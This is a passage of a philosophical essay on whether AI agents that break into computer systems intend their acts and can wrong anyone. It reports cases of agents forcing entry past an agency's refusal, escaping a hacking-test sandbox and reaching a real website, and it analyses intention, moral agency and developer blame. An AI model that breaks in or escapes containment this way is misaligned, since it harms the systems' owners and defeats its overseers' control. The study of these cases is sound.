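Most defenders of the causal theory are realists about mental states, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and would say that the system must really have internal states that represent the portal and the figures, not just be usefully predicted as if it did. They have some reason to be suspicious, because people readily see wants and beliefs in simple animated objects that plainly have neither. Dennett's standard is stricter than this habit, since it requires the description to predict things that we couldn't otherwise predict. Still, it makes having goals a matter of degree, and a realist will think that any successful predictions succeed because of something inside the system that we have yet to find.

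Bratman's theory starts from decisions about the future, which Davidson had at first neglected. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) recalls that he had expected intending to do something to be simple to explain once he understood acting with an intention. Instead, he found it the hardest of the three uses of "intention" that Anscombe had distinguished, and he came to think that the other two depended on it.

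For Bratman, an intention is a commitment to a plan and can't be reduced to a desire plus a belief. Once a woman has settled on taking the morning train, she stops comparing trains with flights, turns down a late dinner that would make her oversleep, and starts thinking about how to get to the station. Merely wanting to take the train need not lead her to do any of this. It would also be irrational for her to intend to spend the same evening in both Paris and Rome, although she could want to do both.

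The Medicare agent showed some of this pattern. It kept to the question while changing its methods, and when it had trouble finding the figures, it looked for another way to get them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat breaking a complex goal into smaller ones and ordering them as a mark of a more capable agent, and this is close to what Bratman meant by filling in a plan. It is less clear that the agent had settled anything. A plan ought to survive passing temptations and limit what else its owner takes on, but a system that exists to do one task has very little else to take on. Still, the entry fits Bratman's description of an intended means much better than the agency's clean-up bill does. The agent had no use for the bill, and wouldn't have looked for another way to cause one if the first had failed.

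### The argument that AI agents are instruments

A more sceptical view is that all of this describes a very sophisticated tool. An article in Social Europe defends it, using the Hugging Face break-in as its main example. Its author defines agency as "the capacity to originate own goals" and proposes a simple test for it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A real agent can originate its own goals.
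2. Anything that can do this can refuse a task because of its own values or interests.
3. The AI agents in the Hugging Face case could not refuse a task on such grounds.
4. So they were not real agents, however skilful they were.

The evidence for the third premise is that the agents stuck to their assignment even when it made no sense. Between 30 and 40 per cent of the test tasks were impossible to solve as set. The author thinks real agents would have questioned the tasks and tried to escape to be free, whereas these agents escaped to do the assignment better.

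One objection is that human employees also carry out pointless and harmful orders. If a manager tells a clerk to break into a rival firm's office and he does, nobody concludes that the clerk was literally a tool. According to the article, what matters is whether the clerk could have refused. To obey, he had to overcome his own judgement or values, or at least some discomfort, while the AI agents had nothing to overcome.

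This is a sensible answer, but it makes the third premise harder to support. An employee who never refuses an order might still be able to, so most of the agents going along with the attack doesn't show that they were unable to refuse. An agent also doesn't need to want freedom. Many people commit themselves fully to a job that somebody else gave them, and a few do this even with an absurd job.

The same article reports that a minority of the agents refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical. Taken at face value, these refusals pass the article's own test. The article discounts them because the same models refused in some runs and joined in others, which suggests random variation rather than principle. But people are inconsistent too, and a clerk who refuses to pick a lock one day and picks one a few days later probably had agency both times. Finding out what the variation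 depends on would be more informative. If agents refused more often when the harm to outsiders was plainer, or when the owner's objection was explicit, they would seem to be responding to reasons. The article's explanation would be more convincing if refusals came and went with trivial changes in wording.

*The Hugging Face Incident* disputes the claim that the agents had only the goals that people gave them. Developers train these systems by rewarding success at tasks, and the essay argues that this instils goals that nobody wrote down: to succeed at the task in hand, to repeat the kinds of action that brought success before, and to gain abilities that help with tasks in general. It reports that one of OpenAI's earlier models silently used a calculator to add one and one in about 5 per cent of conversations that had nothing to do with arithmetic, apparently because training had rewarded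 using the calculator. Nobody asked for this behaviour, though it looks more like a habit than a goal.

Both writers discuss Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI system that is ordered to make paperclips and destroys humanity to make more of them. Social Europe presents the machine as a dangerous instrument with no agency. *The Hugging Face Incident* presents it as the standard case of an AI whose goals have gone wrong, and adds that it too was "only doing what it was told". They agree about what the machine would do, so part of their disagreement is about the word "agency", whose meaning can vary widely. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, a system that pursues a single goal directly is already an agent, and only the highest level requires it to generate its own goals without limit.

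Another difficulty with the origin-of-goals test is that it examines where a system's final goal came from, when the question about a break-in concerns the means. People object to the means the Medicare agent used, which no person chose, rather than to its final goal. A hired burglar also gets his final goal from somebody else, yet he certainly intends to get into the house. The test may still help us judge whether a system can deserve blame, but a system could fail it and still intend many of the things it does.

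### A formal definition of intention

A legal code or a safety test would need something more precise than a comparison with burglars. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention mathematically. The idea is that you intend an outcome if you would have acted differently had your act made no difference to it. For example, a man who waters his garden to keep his roses alive intends their survival, because he wouldn't water it if they were certain to live anyway.

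The definition describes the world as a set of variables, such as whether the agent gets into the files, with equations for how each depends on others. The agent assigns a probability to each way it thinks the world might be, and a utility, a number for how much it values the result, to each complete result. An action's expected utility (EU) is the average of these utilities, weighted by the probabilities.

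An action counts as intended if the agent performed it, had at least one alternative, and could not have expected a higher utility from any alternative. Intending an *outcome* takes two further steps. Let *O* be one or more variables, *a* the action taken, and REF(*a*) a reference set of other actions that we compare with *a*. The agent intends to affect *O* by doing *a* if and only if there is a set *O′*, which includes everything in *O* and possibly more, such that:

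- (a) EU(*a*) ≤ the highest EU, among the actions *a′* in REF(*a*), of doing *a′* with the variables in *O′* fixed at the values that *a* would have given them; and
- (b) for every strict subset *S* of *O′*, EU(*a*) > the highest EU, among the actions *a′* in REF(*a*), of doing *a′* with only the variables in *S* fixed in this way.

Condition (a) means that if the results in *O′* were guaranteed whatever the agent did, some other action would be at least as good. Condition (b) excludes from *O′* any result not needed to meet condition (a). The definition uses the larger set *O′* to cover people who act for several reasons at once, since guaranteeing only one of the results might not change their minds.

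Finally, the agent intends to bring about a particular outcome, *O* = *o*, if and only if it intends to affect *O*, considers *o* a possible result of *a*, and expects at least as much utility from *o* as from any other value of *O* that it considers a possible result of *a*.

### Asking for access or breaking in

Suppose that an AI agent needs a figure from an agency's files, and can either ask for access or break in. The numbers are invented:

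- Asking gets it into the files 30 per cent of the time. Breaking in works 80 per cent of the time.
- If it gets into the files, it always finds the figure, which is worth 10 units of utility to it.
- Breaking in costs 1 unit of effort. Asking costs nothing.
- Breaking in has a 10 per cent chance of causing an outage, which the agent values at −5.

Asking has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 = 3, and breaking in has an expected utility of (0.8 × 10) − 1 − (0.1 × 5) = 6.5. The agent therefore breaks in, and breaking in is an intended action. To find out which outcomes the agent intended, we calculate what the expected utility of asking would have been if some results of the break-in had happened anyway.

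| What we fix as the break-in would have left it | Expected utility of asking | At least 6.5? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | No |
| Access | 8 | Yes |
| The outage | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 | No |
| Access and the outage | 8 − 0.5 = 7.5 | Yes, but access alone is enough |

If the chance of access were fixed at the break-in's 80 per cent whichever option the agent chose, it would ask, because asking saves effort and avoids the risk of an outage. It therefore intends to affect access, and since getting in is better for it than staying out, it intends to get in. The same calculation shows that it intends to find the figure. The agent values only the figure for its own sake, so the figure is the end and access is a means. The outage is a side effect. Condition (b) excludes it because every set of results that includes the outage and meets condition (a) would still meet (a) without it.

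Suppose a second agent has the same options and chances, but values an outage at +60. Breaking in is worth 8 − 1 + 6 = 13. Asking would be worth 8 if access were guaranteed, 9 if the outage were guaranteed, and 14 if both were. The agent would give up the break-in only if both were guaranteed, so it intends both. The two agents' break-ins would look the same to an observer, though the second agent wanted to do damage. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would probably prefer to say that it *hoped* for the outage, because they find "intends" a strange word for an unlikely outcome such as winning the lottery.

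Neither agent intends, in Scanlon's narrow sense, to override the owner's wishes as such. If we add a variable for whether the owner consents, guaranteeing that the owner doesn't consent gives neither agent a reason to ask instead. The same is true of the thief who copied the hospital's records, since he would happily have taken them with the hospital's permission. Trespass is still wrong without this intention, because an intruder can trespass without wanting the owner to object.

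Whether an agent intends a harm depends on how we describe the case. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless it hits one man on a loop of side track, where his body will stop it. If the hit and his death are separate variables, someone who diverts the trolley intends the hit but not the death. If one variable covers both, she intends the death. They think the single variable is appropriate for somebody who can't imagine the hit without the death. The same would be true of an agent whose only way into the files was to crash the server. This is Bennett's problem about the civilians who need only seem dead, and the mathematics doesn't solve it, because somebody still has to judge whether to use one variable or two.

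The choice of alternatives also affects which intentions we find. In another of their examples, a man can save Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes, save George and keep the shoes, or do nothing. He saves George. If we compare this only with doing nothing, he intended to save George and had no intention concerning his shoes. If we also compare it with saving Tom and Jim, he intended to spare the shoes as well. Similarly, if an agent breaks in because asking would take too long, we will miss its intention to save time unless we include asking among its alternatives.

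### Testing for intention from outside

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) keeps the basic idea of the earlier definition and repairs two faults. In its simplest version, an agent intended an outcome *o* if "guaranteeing that another action a' also caused o would make a' just as good". The full definition adds that an agent intends outcomes in particular circumstances. For example, a recommendation system that tries to maximise viewing time does best when a viewer falls asleep with the app running, but it can't make anyone fall asleep. Under the earlier definition, the system intended people to watch only when they were asleep, because that was the best outcome. The new definition gives the opposite and more sensible result that the system intentionally causes viewing only where its choice of programme makes a difference.

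The repair also has an odd consequence. Suppose the agency would have granted the agent's request for access. Asking and breaking in would then both have led to access, so under the repaired definition the agent did not intentionally cause its access by breaking in. That is acceptable if the definition is about intentionally making a difference, but it would be a poor account of what the agent was trying to do.

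Both definitions are subjective, in that they depend on what the agent believes about the world. In a standard example, a man driving to his uncle's house to murder him is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who happens to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. The model in Irregular's test that took a real website for part of its exercise made a similar mistake. If it had intentions, it intended to get into its practice target, not a stranger's website.

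Researchers can't yet directly read an AI system's model of the world, so Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural definition. Under this definition, a system was trying to bring about an outcome if it acts differently when the situation is changed to guarantee that outcome. They show that this matches the subjective definition for an ideal system, which always chooses the best action however the situation changes, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

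The researchers tried the method on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. When a user described a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the researchers added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By the definition, this change meant that it had intended the user to get help. In another test, the researchers told the model to make a user say "banana". It kept giving hints when the user mentioned an apple, and stopped when the user mentioned a banana. When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey", as we would expect if it could intend a means.

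The method can also correct a wrong guess about a system's goal. Researchers trained a program to play a video game in which the coin was always at the far end of the level. When they put the coin directly in front of the program, it still ran to the end, so it had never been trying to get the coin. This counts against the claim that AI systems only pursue goals that people define, because the researchers had wanted the program to collect coins.

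Researchers could test a break-in the same way, inside a properly closed environment. They could give the agent the figure and see whether it still tries to enter. They could give it permission to read the files and see whether it stops forcing its way in. They could also tell it that the server will fail that night anyway and see whether it carries on. An agent like the first one in the example would stop in the first two cases and carry on in the third.

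### The objection from understanding

Critics will say that such tests measure behaviour and leave out understanding. A thermostat stops heating a room that is already warm, so it seems to pass the test for intending the warmth, though nobody thinks it knows what warmth is. Ward and colleagues admit that their behavioural definition may apply to a broad range of systems. They also found a case in which it may have gone wrong. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it, and named it. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. The added sentence was supposed to establish only that the user already had this knowledge, but it is at least as likely that it also alerted the model to what the text was about, or tipped the balance from being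 helpful to being cautious.

The reply is that the definition becomes more appropriate the more closely a system resembles something that chooses rationally across many different situations. A thermostat responds to one reading in one way. A research agent might change its route when a page is missing, wait when someone promises it a login, and stop when it finds the answer elsewhere. That behaviour is much harder to describe without mentioning the agent's goal. We also judge other people's intentions without inspecting their brains, largely by what they would have done if things had been different.

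This reply supports the claim that an agent can aim at something. If an agent reliably adapts in these ways, it seems unreasonable to deny that it was trying to get into the files. But critics can accept that and still ask what the agent understands about the files. We know that a human burglar understands what it is for a house to belong to somebody, because we have seen people like him defend their own houses. An agent could skillfully track logins, servers and error messages without understanding that anyone would mind the intrusion.

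Ward and colleagues' method gives some help here if we vary the owner instead of the outcome. Researchers could keep the task and the obstacles fixed and change only whether the files belong to the agent's own developer, to a stranger who doesn't care or to a hospital that has asked it to stay out. If the agent behaved the same way each time, ownership would have played no part in its choice. That would show contempt for the owner in a person who knew whose files they were, but not in a system that had never grasped what owning something means. If the agent held back only at the hospital, it would be much harder to dismiss the idea that it understood ownership, although researchers would have to check that it wasn't simply reacting to the word "hospital".

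## Whether a machine can do wrong or only cause harm

Suppose an AI agent stayed out of a hospital's files because the hospital had refused it access. It would have treated the refusal as a reason, which takes more than pursuing a goal. Philosophers usually expect something like this of a moral agent. Brey (2014) describes the traditional moral agent as a being that knows right from wrong and can freely choose what to do in light of that knowledge. If nobody and nothing behind a break-in fits that description, the break-in can harm people but can't wrong them.

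### What a moral agent needs

Excuses help identify the conditions for moral responsibility. Someone who says "I didn't know it was your coat" is denying knowledge, and someone who says "he pushed me" is denying control. Courtenage (2023) notes in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza match conditions to excuses in this way.

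Fischer and Ravizza's own account of control, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), requires that whatever produces a person's action, such as his ordinary deliberation, responds to reasons, but not that he could have done something else. He must recognise an intelligible pattern of reasons, some of them moral, and there must be some circumstances in which he would act on a good reason to stop. A thief who knows that patients' privacy counts against copying their records, and copies them anyway, still has control if he would have gone home on seeing a guard at the door. The person must also have come to see himself as a fair target of other people's resentment and gratitude. Someone who can't grasp what others want from him when they blame him doesn't meet this condition.

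| | Knows what it is doing | Controls what it does | Responds to moral reasons | Understands blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Partly | Mostly | No | No |
| Small child | Partly | Partly | Barely | Barely |
| Sleepwalker | Not while asleep | Not while asleep | Not while asleep | Only when awake |
| Psychopath | Yes | Yes | Philosophers disagree | Knows what others think |
| Corporation | Yes, through staff and records | Yes | If it has suitable procedures | If it can answer critics |
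| AI agent | In part, judging by its behaviour | In part | Philosophers disagree | Can discuss it |

A dog scolded for eating a guest's dinner probably learns only that eating dinners gets it scolded. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, counts toddlers as agents but not yet moral agents, because they lack moral concepts. In a different kind of case, a Canadian named Kenneth Parks drove about 23 kilometres to his parents-in-law's home in 1987, attacked them both and killed his mother-in-law. A jury acquitted him on the basis that he had been asleep. Parks had the capacities of an ordinary moral agent but could not use them that night, whereas the dog lacks them.

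Unlike a dog, which feels a scolding but can't follow the complaint, an AI agent can follow the complaint, at least in words, but as far as anyone knows feels nothing. METR and Social Europe reported that some agents in the Hugging Face case recognised that they were exceeding their tasks or objected on ethical grounds. Such agents can also write a faultless apology. Much of the philosophical dispute is about whether the understanding or the feeling matters.

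### Whether wrongdoing needs a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, tried to define moral agency without settling what goes on inside the agent. They argue that we always describe a system at some "level of abstraction", which is a choice of which features to observe. A system is an agent at that level if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without a stimulus, and can change the rules by which its state changes. They treat morality as a threshold on the observed features. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it.

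Suppose we observe only how many closed files an agent opens, and set the threshold at zero. A research agent that uses only public pages for a year and then opens one closed file becomes evil in this technical sense. Floridi and Sanders would call it accountable, because it is the source of the harm, but not responsible unless it also had the right intentional states. This distinction lets investigators identify the system that needs correcting or switching off without deciding whether it has a mind.

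Véliz (2021) objects in *Moral zombies* that morality is about evaluating conduct, so nobody can identify a moral agent and leave open whether it is responsible for what it does. Floridi and Sanders can reply that we do this with children, since a parent may say that a toddler broke a vase without blaming the toddler. But the parent is reporting a cause, and it is hard to see what calling the toddler a "moral" agent adds to the report.

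The conclusion also depends heavily on the level of abstraction. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a 2008 reply to Floridi and Sanders, uses the same method to show differences between people and computers. The research agent and the man with the grudge are alike if we look only at the files they opened, but they differ if we also look at who set the task and who could have changed the software. The agency needs to know these things before it can complain to anyone.

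The philosopher Deborah Johnson took a nearly opposite view in *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006). She argued that behaviour is action only if it comes from a mental state such as an intention to act, and that computers have no mental states. But she thought computers differ morally from rocks because people design them for purposes. A system still serves those purposes after its designers have finished their work, much as a landmine still does what soldiers wanted after the war is over. When someone uses a computer, the result depends on the designer's intentions, the user's intentions and the way the system works. Johnson therefore called computer systems moral entities. She considered them part of what people do, and thought moral criticism should be directed at the people.

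This fits a landmine better than it fits the Medicare agent, since nobody had designed that agent to enter the portal. Tests like those Ward and colleagues proposed might even show that it was aiming to get in. Semler also lists Johnson among the sceptics who seem to presuppose that a moral agent must be conscious. Johnson could answer that unpredictable behaviour need not be free (a die roll is unpredictable too), and that the agent's tendency to look for a way round an obstacle came from training that people chose. This answer explains why the developers remain morally relevant, but it doesn't show that the agent had no intentions of its own.

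### Whether it needs feelings

A more specific proposal is that machines cannot do wrong because they lack sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. Véliz compares algorithms to philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave exactly as we do but have no experiences. If a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, the zombie will move, but Véliz doubts that a being that has never felt pain would move for that reason.

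She generalizes from that doubt, arguing that moral agents act for moral reasons and that acting for a moral reason involves caring about something. A being that feels nothing can't care about anything, so its "values" are only weighted items on a list. Algorithms feel nothing, as far as the evidence shows, so they aren't moral agents.

People now change what AI agents do by arguing with them in plain English. This weakens one part of Véliz's case, her 2021 claim that an algorithm can't be persuaded with good reasons, only programmed. She could say that the agents respond to the words and not to the reasons, but then her argument would depend entirely on the claim about feelings.

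Semler rejects that claim. We understand the moral importance of many things we have never experienced. Someone who has never been a refugee can understand why a refugee's situation matters, and people can see why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer without any idea of what its suffering is like. They rely on facts about pain that can be known without feeling it, such as that creatures in pain want it to stop. Semler argues that a machine without experiences could know all of this, want others' lives to go well, and act on that basis.

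Véliz's position allows the reply that everyone in these examples has felt *some* pain, and perhaps that allows them to extend their understanding to refugees and octopuses. Semler concedes that no known being has moral understanding without any experience at all, so the idea that one could is speculative. But Semler also asks why a little experience should be enough. A person who has sometimes been sad can't claim to understand depression on that basis.

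Véliz and Semler disagree in a similar way about psychopaths. Véliz argues that psychopaths show intelligence isn't enough for moral agency, because they can report what other people think wrong but feel no guilt about doing it. She cites evidence that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous. Semler replies that psychopaths may be moral agents, but bad ones, or that their difficulty may lie in governing themselves rationally.

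Véliz's argument is most convincing for cruelty, but break-ins are usually a different kind of wrong. The stranger who walks through a house and leaves everything in place wrongs the owner without hurting her. To understand this, he needs to know that she is entitled to decide who comes in, and it isn't obvious that he would learn this from feeling pain. Véliz could reply that the entitlement matters only because people mind when others ignore it. That may be true, but a visitor can respect a custom whose appeal he has never felt, simply because he knows his hosts care about it.

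She also has a practical worry that if we treat machines as wrongdoers, the people who built them will escape blame. We should take this seriously, but it can't show that machines are not moral agents. Blaming a machine need not excuse its builders, just as blaming a hired burglar doesn't excuse the person who hired him.

### What companies show

Many people think that companies can do wrong, even though companies have no feelings. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) uses this to argue that machines might be able to do wrong too. He sets three conditions for being fit to bear responsibility. The agent must be able to judge its options as right or wrong and respond to those judgements, it must have the information it needs to make them, and it must control which option it takes.

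A well-organised company can meet these conditions. It may have an ethics committee whose decisions change what it does, and it can give reasons when outsiders challenge its conduct. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls such an entity "conversable". OpenAI showed some of this in its answers to the Australian committee. List sees no reason in principle why electronics couldn't support the same abilities, but he thought that existing systems had not reached this standard. He also doesn't argue that a machine must be responsible whenever people can't find anyone else to blame.

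Courtenage thinks the comparison between machines and companies fails. A machine's designers settle in advance the beliefs and desires that guide its choices, so it resembles a person whom somebody has secretly manipulated, and we normally excuse such a person. People also design a company's structure, but the company's choices depend on the choices of its human members, who are free.

List answers that it doesn't matter how an entity comes to respond to reasons, so long as the entity as a whole does. Courtenage also allows that a machine designed loosely enough might have enough freedom to be responsible. Present-day agents seem closer to that than to the manipulated person, because someone who manipulates a man into a burglary wants the burglary, while nobody wanted the Medicare agent to break in. Still, a company contains people who can feel ashamed, argue with their colleagues or resign,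 and an AI agent doesn't, so List's comparison between the two isn't enough by itself to answer Véliz.

List also proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems or their legal representatives are fit to bear responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on List, argues that requiring machines to be moral is too onerous and questions whether an agreement to transfer liability can make anyone responsible who wasn't already.

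None of these positions gives us good grounds for calling the agents of 2026 wrongdoers. Floridi and Sanders don't claim that accountability makes a machine blameworthy, Johnson and Véliz deny that machines are moral agents, and nobody has shown that the agents of 2026 met List's conditions. We can reasonably assume for now that they had no duties, but this causes a problem for the victim.

### Whether something without duties can violate a right

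On the standard view, which owes much to the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, a right against someone comes with a duty on that person's part. The agency's right that the man with the grudge stay out of its files is the same thing, seen from the other side, as his duty to the agency to stay out. The following claims then can't all be true:

1. The break-in violated the agency's right to keep others out of its files.
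2. Nothing violates a right unless somebody breaches the matching duty.
3. The AI agent had no duties.
4. No human being breached a duty that matches this right.

Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Self-Defense* (1991) gives a reason to reject claim 2. She imagines that you are sunbathing on your deck when a villain pushes a fat man off the cliff above. If he lands on you, he will survive and you will die. You can save yourself only by moving your awning, which will deflect him to his death. Thomson thought you may move it because he would otherwise violate your right that he not kill you, even though he is blameless and isn't *doing* anything. You may not save yourself by killing a bystander, because a bystander isn't about to violate any right of yours.

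Michael Otsuka replied in *Killing the Innocent in Self-Defense* (1994) that the falling man has no more control over what is happening than a falling stone. Since a stone can't violate anybody's rights, Otsuka argued, the man can't either, and he has the same right as a bystander not to be killed. Otsuka accepted the unwelcome conclusion that you may not kill him to save yourself. Jeff McMahan similarly argued that boulders and charging tigers can't violate rights because no moral constraint applies to them.

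Many people remain confident that you may move the awning, and this is the best evidence for Thomson's view. But there are other explanations. Jonathan Quong argues that each of us is permitted to give our own life some priority, which could justify moving the awning even if the falling man violates no right.

The evidence is weaker still when the threat is a machine. Security staff are permitted to shut down an AI agent that is breaking into their network. But if the software has no rights, they need no special justification for deleting it, just as nobody needs one for smashing a falling stone. So we can't infer from their permission to stop the agent whether it was violating a right. Thomson's view also seems to imply that a storm violates the agency's rights by knocking out its website. That is hard to believe, so it seems better to keep claim 2.

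### When people hand over the decision

The philosopher Linda Eggert discusses the same problem in *Autonomised Harming*, mainly with self-driving cars and autonomous weapons in mind. She is unwilling to treat the victims as merely unlucky. Being hit by a self-driving car is not quite like being hit by a careless driver, but it also differs from being struck by lightning, and people who had a right not to suffer the harm should have a claim to a remedy. She doubts that Thomson's view can solve the problem, for roughly the same reason as McMahan.

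Engineers could instead program machines to behave as if they had duties. Eggert compares this to a person in a closed room who gives correct moral answers by looking them up in a rulebook. She thinks this process lacks moral receptiveness. Moral receptiveness is her term for a moral agent's ability to see that a situation raises a moral question and to weigh conflicting considerations, together with the desire to get the answer right.

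On Eggert's view, some excuses no longer apply when the decision to harm is made by a machine without moral agency. We may forgive a frightened soldier who shoots a civilian by mistake, but an autonomous weapon can't be frightened, so she thinks the rules for such weapons should be stricter. Some permissions may disappear too. A driver need not sacrifice her own life to save five strangers, but it doesn't follow that a government may let manufacturers sell cars that always put their passengers first.

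An act that is forbidden to a person might even become permissible when a machine does it. Most people think it would be wrong to push a man off a footbridge into the path of a runaway trolley, even if that were the only way to save five others. Part of the reason may be the pusher's own relation to the man he is using, and a robot has no such relation to anyone. But if our reasoning implied that we could make the push permissible just by stationing a robot on the bridge, that reasoning would be badly flawed. Eggert suggests looking to the rights of the man on the bridge, which are the same whoever or whatever pushes him. For the same reason, a company couldn't make it acceptable to read other people's files by having software do it.

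More constructively, Eggert suggests that delegating a decision to a machine can itself be a wrong. She thinks we owe it to one another, as far as we can, to entrust decisions about people's rights only to agents capable of wanting to do the right thing. But machines may do less harm than the people they replace. Eggert agrees that it would be perverse to prefer more harm just so that somebody could be held to account, so this duty is sometimes outweighed.

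It is also less clear how the duty applies to the break-ins. Whoever set up the Medicare task delegated a search for spending figures, and never decided to let software choose whether to respect the agency's refusal. But an agent that is free to choose how it finds an answer will sometimes be denied access, and whoever delegated the search has then also delegated the decision about how to respond.

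### Who can answer the complaint

This suggests that claim 4 is the one to reject, at least in many cases. A farmer's right to keep other people's animals off his land forbids his neighbour to drive her dog onto it, and also requires her to take reasonable care that the dog doesn't get in. If she leaves the gate open and the dog kills his lambs, she has breached a duty, although the dog hasn't, and the farmer has suffered a wrong as well as a loss. An organisation's right to keep others out of its files plausibly puts a similar duty on anyone who runs an AI agent that could reach them.

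The agency's complaint against a careless developer would then be that the developer released an agent that might not treat a refusal as a reason to stop, and did too little to restrain it. Other organisations that the agent could have entered, but didn't, might complain of being put at risk, but the agency can complain that it was actually harmed.

It has no such complaint against the AI agent unless the agent is a moral agent. When Albanese said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", he was describing what it did. If he was also demanding an explanation and an apology, only people or a company could provide them.

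List's account helps identify who shares responsibility within the company, namely people who knowingly operated the system, authorised its use or designed it. An employee who only typed in a question about skin medicines would bear little responsibility compared with whoever decided what the model could access and who would monitor it. The company itself can also properly be held responsible if it has, or should have had, procedures for judging such risks. When a thief uses an AI agent to steal health records, the victims have the same complaint against him as if he had copied the records himself.

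All of this holds only if somebody failed to take the care they owed. If the developers did everything careful people would have done and the agent got in anyway, nobody has wronged the agency, even if somebody owes it compensation.

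## What the developers could foresee and control

When an AI agent breaks into somebody's computers, its developers' blame depends partly on whether they wanted the break-in, expected it, worried about it or never thought of it. The agent's behaviour alone doesn't reveal which. Similarly, if a neighbour leaves her gate open and her dog gets out and kills lambs, she is more to blame if she saw the dog pushing at the gate that morning, and more still if she wanted the lambs dead.

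### Four grades of fault

American criminal lawyers classify such states of mind using the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962. Its drafters wanted legislatures to stop using vague words such as "maliciously" and choose from four defined terms. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* lists them from most to least culpable: purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. In each row below, an AI agent enters the same hospital's closed files, and only the state of mind of the people behind it changes.

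| Grade | Test in the Code | Version of the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The result is the person's conscious object | A manager wants the files and tells the agent to get them, by force if the hospital refuses |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | A researcher wants only a statistic, but knows that the hospital will refuse and that the agent always forces its way past a refusal |
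| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | A team has seen the agent force its way into closed files in 2 of its last 50 runs, and starts it again because a deadline is near |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk, but isn't | The records of those 2 runs are in a folder that nobody on the team has opened |

The manager can't excuse himself by saying he allowed force only if the hospital refused. Under the Code, a conditional purpose is still a purpose unless the condition removes the harm the law exists to prevent. The researcher isn't excused either if she avoids finding out whether the files are closed. If she thinks it highly probable that they are, she counts as knowing, unless she actually believes they are open.

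To count as reckless or negligent, ignoring or missing a risk must also be a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. Whether a risk is unjustifiable depends partly on why people take it. A 4 per cent chance of a break-in might be acceptable in a test that could protect hundreds of hospitals, but it is much harder to accept in a rehearsal for a product launch.

The grades rank attitudes to the same harm, so a purposeful wrong isn't always worse than a reckless one. A laboratory that recklessly endangers a hospital's life-support systems does something far worse than someone who purposely breaks in to read one unimportant memo. The gap between the top two grades, purpose and knowledge, is also open to dispute. On Thomson and Scanlon's view, the researcher who knows what her agent will do acts just as impermissibly as the manager, though the manager may deserve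 more blame.

In a company, the relevant knowledge is often scattered. One employee has read the records of the bad runs, another decides to start the next run, and neither consciously disregards a risk. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, an article on how the law should treat machine conduct that looks intentional, note that courts convict corporations based partly on what the organisation as a whole knew. There is also a moral case for this, because managers are at fault if they have arranged things so that warnings never reach the people who make the decisions.

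### The kind of harm and the path to it

Developers often say that nobody could have predicted exactly what their agent did. This is usually true, but blame doesn't depend on it.

In two old compensation cases, the outcome depended on whether the kind of harm that occurred was foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy took one of the lamps inside, and it fell down the hole and caused an explosion that burned him badly. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but the House of Lords held that it was enough that anyone could have expected a child to get burned playing with the lamps. In the *Wagon Mound* case (1961), a ship had spilled oil in Sydney harbour, and the oil fouled a wharf and later caught fire. The fouling was foreseeable, but the trial judge had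 found that a reasonable person could not have known that this oil would burn on water, so the Privy Council decided that the defendants did not have to pay for the fire damage.

The reason for treating the cases differently also applies to blame. If the workers had taken the lamps away, the boy would not have been burned, however the lamp fell. Someone who can foresee a kind of harm already has enough reason to take a precaution against it, and knowing exactly how it would happen would usually give her no further reason. So blame for an unintended harm requires that a careful person could have foreseen that kind of harm, whether or not she could have foreseen how it would happen.

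Whether a kind of harm was foreseeable depends on how broadly we describe it. A useful description tells a careful person which precaution to take, as "an agent that we have told to hack may hack something outside the test" does. "Something might go wrong" is foreseeable about everything people do, so a description that broad would make us all to blame for every accident, while one that included the date, the victim and the weakness in the software would mean that nobody was ever to blame.

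OpenAI must have thought of that kind of harm before July, because it had tried to keep the hacking exercises inside an isolated environment. The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* calls the escape a scenario that the developers had not anticipated. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, takes the opposite view in her commentary *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026). They may be talking about different things, since a company can expect that its models might try to escape and still be surprised by how they do it.

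Foreseeing a harm doesn't prove that anyone was careless. A builder who realises that people could fall off a balcony, and puts up a good railing, has done what he should. The July test should be judged on whether its safeguards were good enough for models this capable, and whether somebody ought to have checked them when the warning signs appeared.

The Medicare break-in is harder to judge. The kind of harm to foresee was roughly that an agent might force its way past a refusal while looking up something harmless. Whether a careful developer would have expected that in June depends on what its models had done in earlier tests, which outsiders mostly don't know.

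### The Morris worm

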